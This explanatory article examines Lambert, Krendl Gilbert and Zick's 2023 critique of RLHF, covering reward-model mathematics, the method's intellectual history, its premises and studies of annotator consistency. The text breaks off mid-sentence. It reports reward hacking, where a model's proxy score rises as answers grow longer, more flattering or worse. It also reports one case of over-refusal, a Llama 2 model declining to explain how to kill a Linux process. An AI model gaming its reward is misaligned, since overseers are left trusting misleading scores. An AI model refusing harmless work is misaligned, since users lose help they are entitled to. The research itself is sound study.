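# "Entangled Preferences": Lambert, Krendl Gilbert and Zick's critique of RLHF

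## The 2023 paper and the training method it examines

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of what the models produce. Developers use it when they can recognise good output but cannot define it. For example, most people can say which of two short poems they prefer, but hardly anyone could write a rule for a computer to pick the better one. RLHF helped turn language models, which predict the next word of a text, into assistants that answer questions. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude.

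Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick argued in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that RLHF combines ideas from utility theory, control theory and psychology that rest on incompatible premises. Their main concern was the reward model, which turns many people's choices between texts into a single score. Values enter chatbots through reward models, but companies rarely released these models and almost no one scrutinized them, even though finished chatbots were being examined closely inside and outside the companies.

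### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has three steps and starts from a language model that already writes fluent text. Developers have usually also trained the model on sample answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it.

The first is to collect pairwise comparisons. An annotator, often a paid worker, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on the method, Lambert uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a later textbook, Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some projects also ask how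 much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but Anthropic trained the reward model only on which answer they preferred.

In the second step, developers fit the reward model to these choices. They commonly take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it reads a prompt with an answer and returns one number. To connect the numbers with the choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model gives the chance that a judge prefers A as

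$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted share of judgements favouring A is 73%. The prediction is the same for scores of 102 and 101 because it depends only on the difference between them, so a reward score has meaning only in comparison with another score.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

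$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the lower-scoring answer instead, the loss would be 1.31, and training would adjust the scores more.

Equation 1 in the paper's second version reverses the difference in the exponent, printing the loss as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}})$. That formula gives 1.31 where the answer should be 0.31, and a program that minimised it would lower the score of the answer people chose. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the textbook, has the exponent as $r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}$, which makes the loss equivalent to the one above. The reversal is a slip, and the paper's argument does not depend on the equation.

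In the third step the language model trains against the reward model. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges these answers. The algorithm tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

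where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the model from before this step. The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the fixed copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Developers need this brake because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If they push too hard on its score, Lambert warns, the score can keep climbing while the answers get worse, for instance by growing longer or more flattering.

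Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of moves, as in a game, where each move changes the situation for the next, but RLHF treats a model's whole answer as one move with one score.

A newer technique, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues discussed it in the year it appeared. They thought that fewer training steps might leave less room for error, but that without a separate model to inspect, it would be harder to see which values the training had put in. They thought their questions would still apply to it.

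### The authors and the two versions

Lambert, whose doctoral work was in reinforcement learning, was at the Allen Institute for AI when the paper came out. Krendl Gilbert was at the New York Academy of Sciences and Zick at Harvard Law School's Berkman Klein Center. The three had worked together before on proposals for documenting reinforcement-learning systems. Krendl Gilbert also co-wrote a 2023 survey of RLHF's open problems and limits with Stephen Casper and others.

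The paper grew out of an essay, *The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences*, which Lambert published on 27 March 2023 in his newsletter, Interconnects. He was then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Like the later paper, the essay describes how engineers first minimised costs they had written down themselves, then maximised rewards from an environment, and had now moved on to preferences they could only estimate from data. In the essay, Lambert also called for a moderately sized lab to release a generally capable preference model so that academics could test it, and he expected them to find a lot wrong.

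Version 1 of the paper appeared in October 2023 under the title "Entangled Preferences: The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback". Version 2, released in November, dropped the first two words, although Lambert's own textbook still cites the longer title. In the acknowledgements of version 2, Lambert, Krendl Gilbert and Zick thank Silviu Pitis, who had published on the decision theory behind reinforcement learning, for substantial comments on the first version. Version 2 adds a separate premise that human preferences exist at all. It also adds a challenge to the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, which show that no rule for combining individual preferences can meet every one of a short list of fairness conditions. The economist John Harsanyi had avoided this problem by assuming that one person's gain can be weighed against another's loss. With this addition,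 the paper makes the weaker but more accurate claim that the theorems are an obstacle only for those who reject such comparisons.

### The claim and its ten premises

Control engineers can usually write down their goal. If a machine should use as little energy as possible, they can measure its energy use and calculate how close it is to the minimum. RLHF applies much of the same optimisation method to a model of what people prefer in language. Lambert and colleagues argue that, unlike most cost functions, such a model cannot define a definite best behaviour. Their central claim is that RLHF inherited assumptions from each field it drew on, that these assumptions suited those fields' own problems but no longer match how developers use the technique, and that the mismatch explains many of RLHF's unsettled questions.

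Lambert, Krendl Gilbert and Zick prefer the name "reward model" because it describes the model's function as a target for optimisation and does not suggest an accurate picture of human values.

A rival view is that RLHF is ethically neutral. In a 2018 research agenda that the paper quotes, Jan Leike and colleagues called their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback. Lambert and colleagues answer that this leaves the organisation building an application responsible for the ethics, and that it has to specify which ethics it used, whose preferences it included and how it weighed them.

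The paper divides its premises into assumptions, which are explicit in a theoretical literature, and presumptions, which are implicit in common practice. The evidence for a presumption is therefore what developers do. For example, when they reduce graded judgements to a winner and a loser, they act as if pairwise choices were enough. The table puts the ten premises of version 2 into plain words and shows where each one enters the paper's account.

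| Premise | In plain words | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | Human preferences and goals exist. | Early philosophy |
| Assumption 2 | People can quantify and measure every preference and goal. | Utility theory |
| Assumption 3 | A higher reward score means better behaviour. | Psychology and reinforcement learning |
| Assumption 4 | Problems of maximising reward have optimal solutions. | Optimal control |
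| Presumption 1 | Finite data are enough to reach an optimal solution, even in a complex environment. | Reinforcement learning with neural networks |
| Presumption 2 | Reward remains a sound target even though preferences shift with time and context. | The move from rewards to preferences |
| Presumption 3 | Choices between two answers are an adequate basis for human values. | Collecting comparisons |
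| Presumption 4 | Training one model can represent the preferences of many users. | Fitting the reward model |
| Presumption 5 | The only preferences in the model come from the data that developers collected for it. | Fitting the reward model |
| Presumption 6 | RLHF extracts users' preferences uniformly. | Training the language model |

"Entangled Preferences" bases its case on a reading of intellectual history and published training methods, without experiments or proofs. Its criticism of each premise therefore holds only if RLHF depends on that premise and the premise fails for human preferences about text.

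### What the authors ask for

Lambert and colleagues' first request is that companies share more about their reward models and release them in full or in part. Outsiders can find weaknesses in a closed chatbot by attacking it through its public interface, but they cannot do this with a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next system.

They also want direct tests of reward models. The usual practice was to hold back some comparisons from training and measure how often the reward model agreed with them, which reveals little about conflicts between the people who supplied the data. The authors propose a benchmark of prompts in several categories, such as reasoning and factual accuracy, each with one better and one worse answer. It would measure how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. For safety, they suggest comparing the scores of potentially harmful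 texts with those of neutral ones, and searching for odd strings with unexpectedly high or low scores, since a language model in training might learn to exploit them.

The remaining request is the hardest to meet. Developers judged a reward model by the quality of the chatbot they trained on it. Lambert, Krendl Gilbert and Zick want a statement of what a model of human preferences should and should not encode, and accept that this may reduce performance in the short term. They recommend that developers document their goals as a system changes, and that users be able to see which preferences a model's makers intended. They also ask developers whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values, whether a comparison about healthcare should count the same as one about food, and how few people can stand in for a population. They mostly refer to their earlier work for how to decide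 what the statement should contain, and concede that much remains to be done.

### The argument in Lambert's textbook and course

Lambert has since used the argument in his teaching. He began a free online textbook on RLHF in May 2024, and Manning published the print edition, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in July 2026. The chapter based on the paper, *The Nature of Preferences*, keeps much of its wording but drops the ten numbered premises. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, Lambert refers to the paper by name and bases the first half of the session on it. He states the thesis more bluntly than the paper did, saying that RLHF uses the optimisers of reinforcement learning but does not inherit their guarantees.

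Lambert does not oppose the method. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert says that accurately modelling human preferences is a problem nobody can ever completely solve, but also that preference data is so rich that it is hard to replace.

### Preference data in 2026

Preference data has a narrower use than it had in 2023. Where a program can check an answer, for example by comparing it with a known mathematical solution or running tests on code, developers increasingly train on the result of the check. This technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the Mellum 2 language model's developers chose it over RLHF because every prompt in their training set allowed such a check, so they could avoid a separate reward model and its noise. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, advises making tasks checkable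 wherever possible and using learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly cannot be checked. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its main title with Lambert's book, likewise concludes that checkable rewards complement RLHF, which remains necessary for subjective tasks.

The critique therefore no longer covers all of the reinforcement learning used to train a chatbot. It still covers training for tone, taste and helpfulness, which relies most on the notion of a preference.

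Even there, developers often use no new human choices. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) includes an RLHF stage for open-ended quality but collects no new human labels for it. Its developers ran an existing open reward model on prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons, but did not train on the annotators' choices in that set. Other developers replace the learned reward model with a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a language model grades an answer against explicit criteria and the grades then combine into one number, as before.

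Much of the comparison data now comes from AI models instead of people. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI data used to train the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, he also knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it.

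## Costs, rewards and preferences as three different things

Lambert and colleagues distinguish between costs, rewards and preferences. A cost is a measurable quantity that an engineer selects, such as a walking robot's energy use, which can be written as a formula. A reward is a signal for a learner to maximise, such as the score in a video game. A preference is a person's comparison, which can change with time and setting. Two short poems about a goldfish, an example from Lambert's 2026 lecture, have no such formula or score, so someone has to read both and choose.

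In the Interconnects essay, Lambert points out that multiplying a cost by −1 turns it into a reward. In practice, the two differ in how much guidance they provide. Costs such as energy and distance vary smoothly, so almost any small change in behaviour raises or lowers them, whereas many rewards come rarely. In a standard exercise, a program moves a cart with a pole hinged to it. Keeping an upright pole balanced is easy to learn because the program is rewarded for every moment the pole stays up. Swinging a hanging pole up is much harder if the reward comes only near the top, since the program must first get there by luck.

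Costs and rewards are both functions, so the same action in the same situation always gets the same value. Lambert and colleagues argue that preferences lack this property, because an annotator may choose differently tomorrow or on another screen. Lambert compares fitting a reward model to learning from an environment that has several reward functions and no labels showing which one was active.

Costs and preferences are not completely separate, because an engineer's cost function is also a guess at what people want. The guess can be incomplete, since a robot that minimised only energy use would stand still. The engineer can find this mistake by reading the formula and fix it by adding a term for distance covered, but nobody can read a large reward model in that way.

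### Two lines of descent

Lambert and colleagues trace the scoring of choices to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised anyone seeking a good or avoiding an evil to consider its probability as well as its size. Jeremy Bentham's hedonic calculus later put all of life on one scale. Daniel Bernoulli had applied the idea quantitatively by 1738, almost two centuries before Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability*, published in 1931, to which the paper mistakenly dates the first quantitative application. Bernoulli proposed that the utility of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that going from 1,000 to 2,000 ducats adds as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, and he used the formula to work out what a gamble was worth. Ramsey instead showed how a person's choices among bets could reveal the strength of both their beliefs and their desires. Lambert describes this more accurately in his lecture,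 where he credits Ramsey only with quantifying the two together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved when a single utility function can represent a person's choices.

The other line begins with Edward Thorndike's animal experiments. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, recounts how Thorndike shut cats in latched boxes in the 1890s. The first cat to escape from the simplest box scrabbled for 160 seconds before it hit the latch by accident. By its 24th trial, it escaped in six seconds. Thorndike's Law of Effect holds that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely and responses followed by discomfort become less likely. B. F. Skinner built his study of operant conditioning on the same idea, and engineers borrowed the word "reinforcement" in the 1960s.

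Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the least cost, developed separately. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman worked out how to solve a long chain of decisions one stage at a time. The two traditions met in the 1980s. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning (1988) uses each prediction to correct the one before it, instead of waiting for the final outcome. If a backgammon position looks better after a move, for example, the program raises its estimate of the previous position. Chris Watkins's Q-learning (1989) estimates the value of every action in every situation without knowing the rules of the environment. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls reaching it as "the simplest method of all" and sketching a proof that it converges.

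*Entangled Preferences* also wrongly credits the invention of "utility-to-go", the total utility still to come, to Widrow and Hoff's *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). Bellman had published his treatment of future reward three years earlier, and Widrow and Hoff's report describes something else: Adaline, a machine that sorted patterns set on a four-by-four grid of switches. The operator entered a pattern, set another switch to the correct answer and adjusted 17 dials until the error vanished. Adaline learned from correct answers rather than rewards, and nothing it did affected the next pattern. Widrow and Hoff still belong in the history because, as Rawat notes, their rule for correcting errors is mathematically identical to a 1972 model of animal conditioning that anticipated temporal-difference learning. Within RLHF, Adaline most resembles the reward model, which also learns from labelled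 examples.

A more serious gap is the statistics of paired comparison, from which the reward model descends more directly than from Bentham or Ramsey. Lambert and colleagues mention the Bradley-Terry model in one sentence, as the source of the pairwise method, and a related model in a passing suggestion. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry model from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 and Ernst Zermelo's ratings of chess players in 1928 to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice.

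Thurstone assumed that each comparison involves two noisy impressions and that the judge picks whichever is stronger at that moment. His method therefore accounts for inconsistent answers, and the paper's contrast between exact rewards and wavering preferences is too stark. A reward model can represent people wavering around fixed scores, but not changes in the scores themselves.

This literature also shows that the formula requires odds to multiply. If judges favour A over B by 2 to 1, and B over C by 3 to 1, they must favour A over C by 6 to 1. Developers could test this on their own data, whereas Assumption 2, that people can quantify every preference, is so broad that it is hard to test. The formula also doesn't require a theory of utility. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways to derive it, including some from sudden-death play-offs or general principles of statistics.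 A developer can therefore treat the scores as a summary of which answers beat which, without believing that annotators have such numbers in mind.

The wrong dates don't affect the argument, which doesn't depend on who came first. Leaving out paired comparison is a weakness, because the paper concentrates on distant ancestors and hardly examines the nearest one. Ancestry alone also can't show that a method is unsound. Statisticians have used the chess-rating formula for wine tasting and journal citations, and its origin in chess doesn't make it any worse for those purposes. Similarly, RLHF isn't unsound just because it took its optimisers from control theory. A critique has to show that the premises fail in RLHF itself.

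### What the Bellman equation guarantees

The guarantees that Lambert has in mind belong to the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each, fixed probabilities for which state follows, and a fixed reward for each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Bellman's equation gives the best total that a decision-maker can expect from a state $s$:

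$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Rawat's example is a bus engine with low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and leaves an even chance of high mileage in the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and brings the mileage back to low. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high. At high mileage, keeping the engine is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or 4.08, and replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34, or 4.31, so the manager should replace it even though keeping it earns more in the current period.

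David Blackwell proved in 1965 that the equation has exactly one bounded solution and that, with finitely many actions, some fixed rule of behaviour is optimal. A computer can find the solution by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so when $\gamma$ is 0.9, fifty rounds leave at most about half a percent of the initial error.

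This calculation requires known probabilities and rewards. Q-learning doesn't, but the proof that it converges assumes a separate table entry for every action in every state, and infinitely many trials of each. Presumption 1, that finite data are enough in a complex environment, therefore went beyond the theory long before RLHF. Relying on it has often worked. In the 1990s, for example, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned expert backgammon, a game with about 10²⁰ positions, by playing against itself. But a game program can keep producing correctly scored games for as long as it runs, whereas a model trained with RLHF can generate any number of answers without producing a new human judgement.

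### Whether RLHF needs these guarantees

The best defence of RLHF is that it can do without most of this theory. Because it treats a whole answer as one move, Lambert and colleagues themselves class it as a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision per situation. Nothing follows the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, so the future term drops out of Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(x) = \max_y r(x,y).$$

Once training starts, the reward model is usually frozen, and it returns the same score for the same text however much its annotators have since changed their minds. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and at least one has the highest score. Assumption 4, that optimal solutions exist, is then true. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the solution unique and gives it a formula:

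$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model gives high-scoring answers higher probabilities than the starting model does, and the increase is larger when $\beta$ is small. This model is hard to find in practice, but Lambert and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they write that models of human preferences cannot return an explicit optimal behaviour.

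The drawback of this defence is that an action in a contextual bandit has no effect on the next situation, whereas in a conversation the answer shapes the next question. Rawat makes the same point about film recommendations, where this formulation assumes that users' arrivals are independent of what the platform showed them. Rawat calls that assumption a modelling choice rather than a fact about the world.

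MDP theory assumes, without proving it, that the reward is correct wherever the learner goes. This holds in chess, where a program that reaches a position nobody has seen before still gets the right result at the end of the game. A reward model, however, has learned from a limited set of answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers unlike them, where the score is a guess. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this error "decision-dependent", because optimisation changes which answers the reward model scores. Assumption 3, that a higher score means better behaviour, is therefore the most doubtful premise.

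### When a higher score means a worse answer

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict how its environment will respond and then plans with those predictions. Developers train the predictor for accuracy, but a more accurate predictor can lead to worse plans if its remaining errors are about the situations those plans lead to.

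RLHF has three parts whose goals can diverge in a similar way. The reward model is trained to agree with annotators, the language model is trained to score well, and the final tests measure something else, such as performance on exam questions. Lambert and Calandra note that developers treat a rising reward as improvement without proof that the three improve together. Reward models of the time agreed with at most 60–75% of the comparisons held back for testing. They list a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process among the results of "too much RLHF". Their paper is a position paper, and these examples illustrate the mismatch but do not isolate its cause.

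In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton provided controlled evidence by using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimising against weaker ones. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weaker model's score can keep rising while the gold score levels off or falls. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

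Lambert and colleagues cite this experiment but reverse its finding. They say the answers keep changing "without the reward model indicating a higher score", when in fact the score rose as quality fell. The real finding supports their case better, because a developer would notice a stalled score and could stop, but would get no warning from a rising one.

The pattern also appears in newer methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training in which written criteria replace a learned reward model. On medical questions, the proxy score and the stricter gold score rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score then fell from a peak of 31.2% while the proxy climbed to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These tests used questions outside the training distribution, where the damage was greatest.

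Optimising an imperfect score does not always end this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly and optimising it does no harm. With other errors, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The effect of a reward model's errors depends on which answers it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares, in theory, a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst. In this analysis, over-optimisation comes mainly from misranking the best answers, because training moves the language model towards the top of the ranking, and ranking the top answers correctly is enough to guide it. A reward model that agrees with annotators 70% of the time could therefore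 be a good or bad training target, depending on which comparisons make up the other 30%. Assumption 3 is false as a general rule. It can hold for the answers a model reaches early in training and fail for those it reaches later.

### How far the starting model protects

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how large an effect the penalty on drift can have. A good answer has a true acceptability of 0.9 and a bad one 0.4, but the bad answer has a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards, so it scores 0.64 against 0.62 for the good answer.

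Suppose the starting model writes the good answer 100 times as often as the bad one. By the formula for the best model, training multiplies the bad answer's odds relative to the good one by $e^{0.02/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the good answer is still about 14 times as common. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.002 weakens the tie to the starting model, and the same mistake by the reward model then makes the bad answer about 220 times as common as the good one.

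So the defence works only with a suitable $\beta$, and developers cannot tell from the reward score which values are suitable, so they need a separate measure of quality. Changing the algorithm does not remove this need. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation degrades in a similar way as a model drifts further, even though it trains no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the last.

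### The neglected relative

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so it is clearly related to reward modelling. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for it in 2000. Lambert and colleagues found that papers on RLHF hardly mentioned it, and attributed this to developers having arrived at a stable method through engineering. In his 2026 lecture, Lambert still calls it "oddly absent" from practice. Researchers have begun to connect the two, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys this work.

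Work in the older field shows that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes every action equally good. Economists call this a problem of identification. If two explanations predict the same data, collecting more of it won't show which is right. Rawat contrasts the "inference culture" of economics, in which researchers try to discover what people want, with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, in which they usually take the objective as given and look for ways to achieve it. RLHF has to do both, and the paper's distinction between preferences and rewards matches the division between these two tasks.

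Pairwise comparisons are better than behaviour alone for inferring rewards. With enough comparisons linking all the answers, the Bradley-Terry model determines every answer's score up to a shared constant, but only if annotators choose as the model assumes.

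## Whether annotators' choices measure what they value

Training a reward model on only one annotator would avoid disagreements between annotators, but the model would still have to turn her choices into numbers on a single scale. That works only if her preferences have a certain structure and stay the same from one day to the next. Even if they do, her choices might not reflect what she values.

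### When preferences fit on one scale

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem gives conditions under which numbers can represent a person's preferences. It covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, and it relies on four axioms:

- Completeness: she can rank any two options or call them equal. Offered tea or coffee, she can answer "tea", "coffee" or "either".
- Transitivity: her rankings do not run in circles. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water.
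- Continuity: small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference. Some gamble between tea and water is exactly as good to her as a certain coffee.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options changes nothing. If she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if she gave each outcome $x$ a utility $u(x)$ and compared averages:

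$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_x p_A(x)\,u(x) \ \ge\ \sum_x p_B(x)\,u(x),$$

where $p_A(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under gamble $A$. To find the numbers, set water at 0 and tea at 1. If a certain coffee is exactly as good to her as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water, its utility is 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but coffee always lies 70% of the way from water to tea.

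Lambert and colleagues accept that the theorem justifies building such a score in theory, but they doubt that annotators meet its conditions. Measured preferences may stop being transitive, or even comparable, as the setting becomes more complex. Developers may also infer preferences from indirect signs, such as a closed browser tab, that could mean several things. Lambert and colleagues add that the theorem ignores how uncertain and changeable preferences are. The theorem covers only people who satisfy its axioms, so this is more a reason to check whether annotators do than a flaw in the theorem.

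Annotators also never choose between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method measures how much a person prefers tea to coffee by the risks she will take to get tea, while the Bradley-Terry model measures it by how often she picks tea over coffee. If an annotator chose answer A over B every time, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores would grow without limit, whether she thought A slightly better or far better. So a reward score need not be a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, even for an annotator who satisfies all four axioms.

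### Choices, regrets and changing selves

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Lambert and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen's 1973 criticism of this method to separate choice ("what do I want?") from preference ("is X better than Y?"). An annotator might enjoy a flattering comment on her essay and still judge a blunt one to be better, and her click doesn't show which question she answered. Neither answer establishes what a chatbot ought to say, because what people want does not by itself determine what is right. This counts against Presumption 3, that choices between two responses are an adequate basis for human values.

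Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their preferences. Someone may pick celebrity gossip every evening and wish she wanted something else. Lambert and colleagues use his work against Assumption 2, that people can quantify every preference, and point out that RLHF leaves out these higher-level preferences. But developers could ask about them separately, so the example is stronger evidence against relying on comparisons alone than against measurement in general.

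Some behavioural economists go further and treat "preference" as a convenient label for a mixture of habits, duties, social norms and legal limits. That challenges Assumption 1, that preferences exist. RLHF can still be useful despite this challenge if a developer only wants to predict which answers people will pick, but the challenge matters more when a company says its model has learned people's values.

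The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 work is about people whose preferences change over their lives. A 22-year-old graduate may want career advice that puts ambition first and, twenty years later, wish she had received different advice. Asking her more often at 22 would record more precisely what she wanted then, but would not settle whether the advice should serve her younger or her older self. Presumption 2, that reward remains a sound target despite such shifts, does not address this question.

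### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators have no preference to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a judgement only when asked, so it depends on what the question brings to mind. In experiments from 1971, for example, people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected option higher.

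Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for pairs of very similar items scored by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were. The median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, so the annotators who supplied most of the pairs must have been much more consistent for the overall rate to be 20%.

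In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to measurement faults, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

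All 44 cases were in the sample because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% is a share of inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings. The classification is partly circular because Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude as an unstable answer to material that gives no plausible basis for a preference, and then report that every inconsistency about generic material was a non-attitude.

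They tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same thing in different words. Of 281 repeated judgements, 71% stayed within 15 points and 17% moved by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a more technical version. With only three pairs, the 17% may reflect those prompts more than annotators in general.

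The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who gives nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues have not shown that filtering annotators produces a better reward model.

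These figures all concern ratings, but reward models usually learn from choices. An annotator can change her ratings without changing her choice, for example by scoring two answers 50 and 40 on Monday and 80 and 70 on Friday. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistent choices are. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

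They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" (34 of 46) and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better" (17 of 29). The sample is too small for precise conclusions. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the 95% range would run from about 57% to 77%, and for slight preferences it would include 50%. Some of the 24 mismatches may also have been ties the second time rather than reversals, since "about the same" was one of the options.

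A rate of 68% sounds worse than it is, because either of the two choices can go wrong. If an annotator picks the answer she really prefers with probability $p$ each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. On that simple model, she chooses in line with her preference four times out of five, and the majority of five independent choices would match it 94% of the time. The choices in the study were also not purely random, since a model trained on some participants' choices predicted the clear preferences of others with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a general language model asked to judge.

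Ghafouri and colleagues agree that noisy choices can carry a usable signal. They say that choosing A in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference worth training on. They object to errors that depend on the wording or the order of the answers, because more data makes a reward model better at reproducing them. Repeating questions also cannot detect a consistent misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", could pass every retest.

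### Preferences that run in circles

Transitivity is harder to test, because it takes at least three answers to the same question. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but they tested transitivity only in language models acting as judges. GPT-4o preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in 4.7% of the testable cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Random choices would have produced such cycles at least a quarter of the time. The results matter for developers who replace annotators with models, but they do not show how often people's choices form cycles.

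Counting cycles in people's choices would not settle the matter either. Take an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and favours A over B by 2 to 1, B over C by 2 to 1 and therefore A over C by 4 to 1. If she judges each pair once, chance alone will produce a cycle in about 18% of cases:

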